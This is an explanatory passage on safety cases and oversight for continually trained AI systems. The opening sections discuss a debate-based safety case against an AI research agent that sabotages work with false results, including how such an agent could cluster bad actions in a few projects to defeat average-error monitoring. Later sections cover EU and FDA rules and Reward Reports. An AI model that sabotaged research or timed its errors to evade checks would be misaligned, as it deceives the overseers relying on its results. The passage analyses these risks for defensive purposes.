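Buhl and colleagues go beyond updating the evidence by including continued training of the system in their safety case. They consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The agent may be better than humans at this work, so people can't easily judge its answers. In debate training, one AI system argues for an answer while another looks for flaws, and human judgements determine the rewards. They hope this makes honesty the best strategy.

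The safety case makes four main claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays well gives correct answers most of the time.
3. Its error rate will stay below a set limit during deployment.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The claim about deployment depends on continued online training. The company evaluates every answer and action through debate and retrains the system at regular intervals with the original rewards. New kinds of questions therefore become training data, and the system keeps the same incentive to be honest.

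Retraining works only if the system can't do much damage before the next update. Let ρ be the most damage one decision can do, and k the number of decisions between updates. Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if ρ · k is small compared with the total value at stake. If a decision can do at most €50 of damage and the company retrains after every 100 decisions, the loss before an update is at most €5,000. But if a single decision can do €10 million of damage, retraining after every decision would still be too late to prevent it.

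Buhl and colleagues say the argument fails where a few errors can do great harm. In those cases, developers would need other evidence that a system that behaves well in training won't behave differently in deployment. Buhl and colleagues suggest, for example, having the system generate many candidate actions and check them before it acts.

Even in a low-stakes setting, an average error rate may not be enough. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per project, 0.5% of them are bad, and sabotage takes 20 bad actions. The average is five bad actions per project, and if they occur independently, the chance of 20 or more in a project is below one in a million. But if the agent takes all its bad actions in a quarter of its projects, 20 in each, the average is still five and each of those projects contains enough for sabotage. To limit this kind of coordination, the safety case relies on resetting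 the agent's data centre after each project and checking the final paper several times, but a reset can't prevent coordination within a project.

Continued training can also create new risks. One defeater Buhl and colleagues list is that the system may become more capable during deployment and find ways to do harm with fewer actions. They don't think the overall argument is strong with current techniques, and they offer the sketch mainly to guide further research.

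### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies with the Act. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. One reason for the duty, according to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, is that some systems continue to learn after release.

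Most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight.

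*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the postponement as covering sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 72, on post-market monitoring, is in Chapter IX, so the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 appears to apply to it. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the monitoring duty probably has little practical effect until those rules apply.

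The chiller controller may not fall under these rules. Under the 2026 regulation, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely to optimise performance do not count. A provider who sells the controller only as a way to save electricity could therefore argue that it isn't a safety component, even though its mistakes could overheat a server room.

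In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for planned updates to medical devices. Under a law from 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that the plan contain three parts for AI software:

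- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

For a sepsis model, a plan might allow yearly retraining on recent patients if each new version passes a fixed test. Such a plan makes routine updates faster but covers only changes that the manufacturer has foreseen. A plan from 2019 would probably not have included a pandemic that changed what a fever meant. The manufacturer would also need a monitor to detect changes in the world, because the plan deals only with changes to the device.

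### Reward Reports

Safety cases and regulatory files often focus on whether a system meets its requirements. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) call for designers to document how they set up the learning problem. They argue that many risks of reinforcement learning come from this set-up, such as what the system is rewarded for, what information it receives and how far ahead it plans.

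A Reward Report is a living document that records these choices and the reasons for them. It also lists the kinds of feedback the designers considered, the performance measures they chose, and the conditions under which they will revise the report. They can revise it in response to the system's performance, a change in its surroundings, or the effect of one on the other.

For the chiller controller, the report might state that the reward includes electricity but not wear, and that the state doesn't include the number of starts. The designers could add that they will reconsider both choices if the second chiller starts more than three times a day. An engineer who later finds a worn compressor would then know to check those choices. A temperature log alone wouldn't show that the designers had left wear out of the reward.

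Gilbert and colleagues want outside bodies to be able to audit these reports and challenge the choices in court. They also recommend making the reports part of continuous monitoring in safety-critical fields. But a condition that triggers a revision of the report does not itself change how the machine runs. In the chiller example, the report would require engineers to reconsider the reward after too many starts, and the safety case would also require the second chiller to keep running until they had done so.
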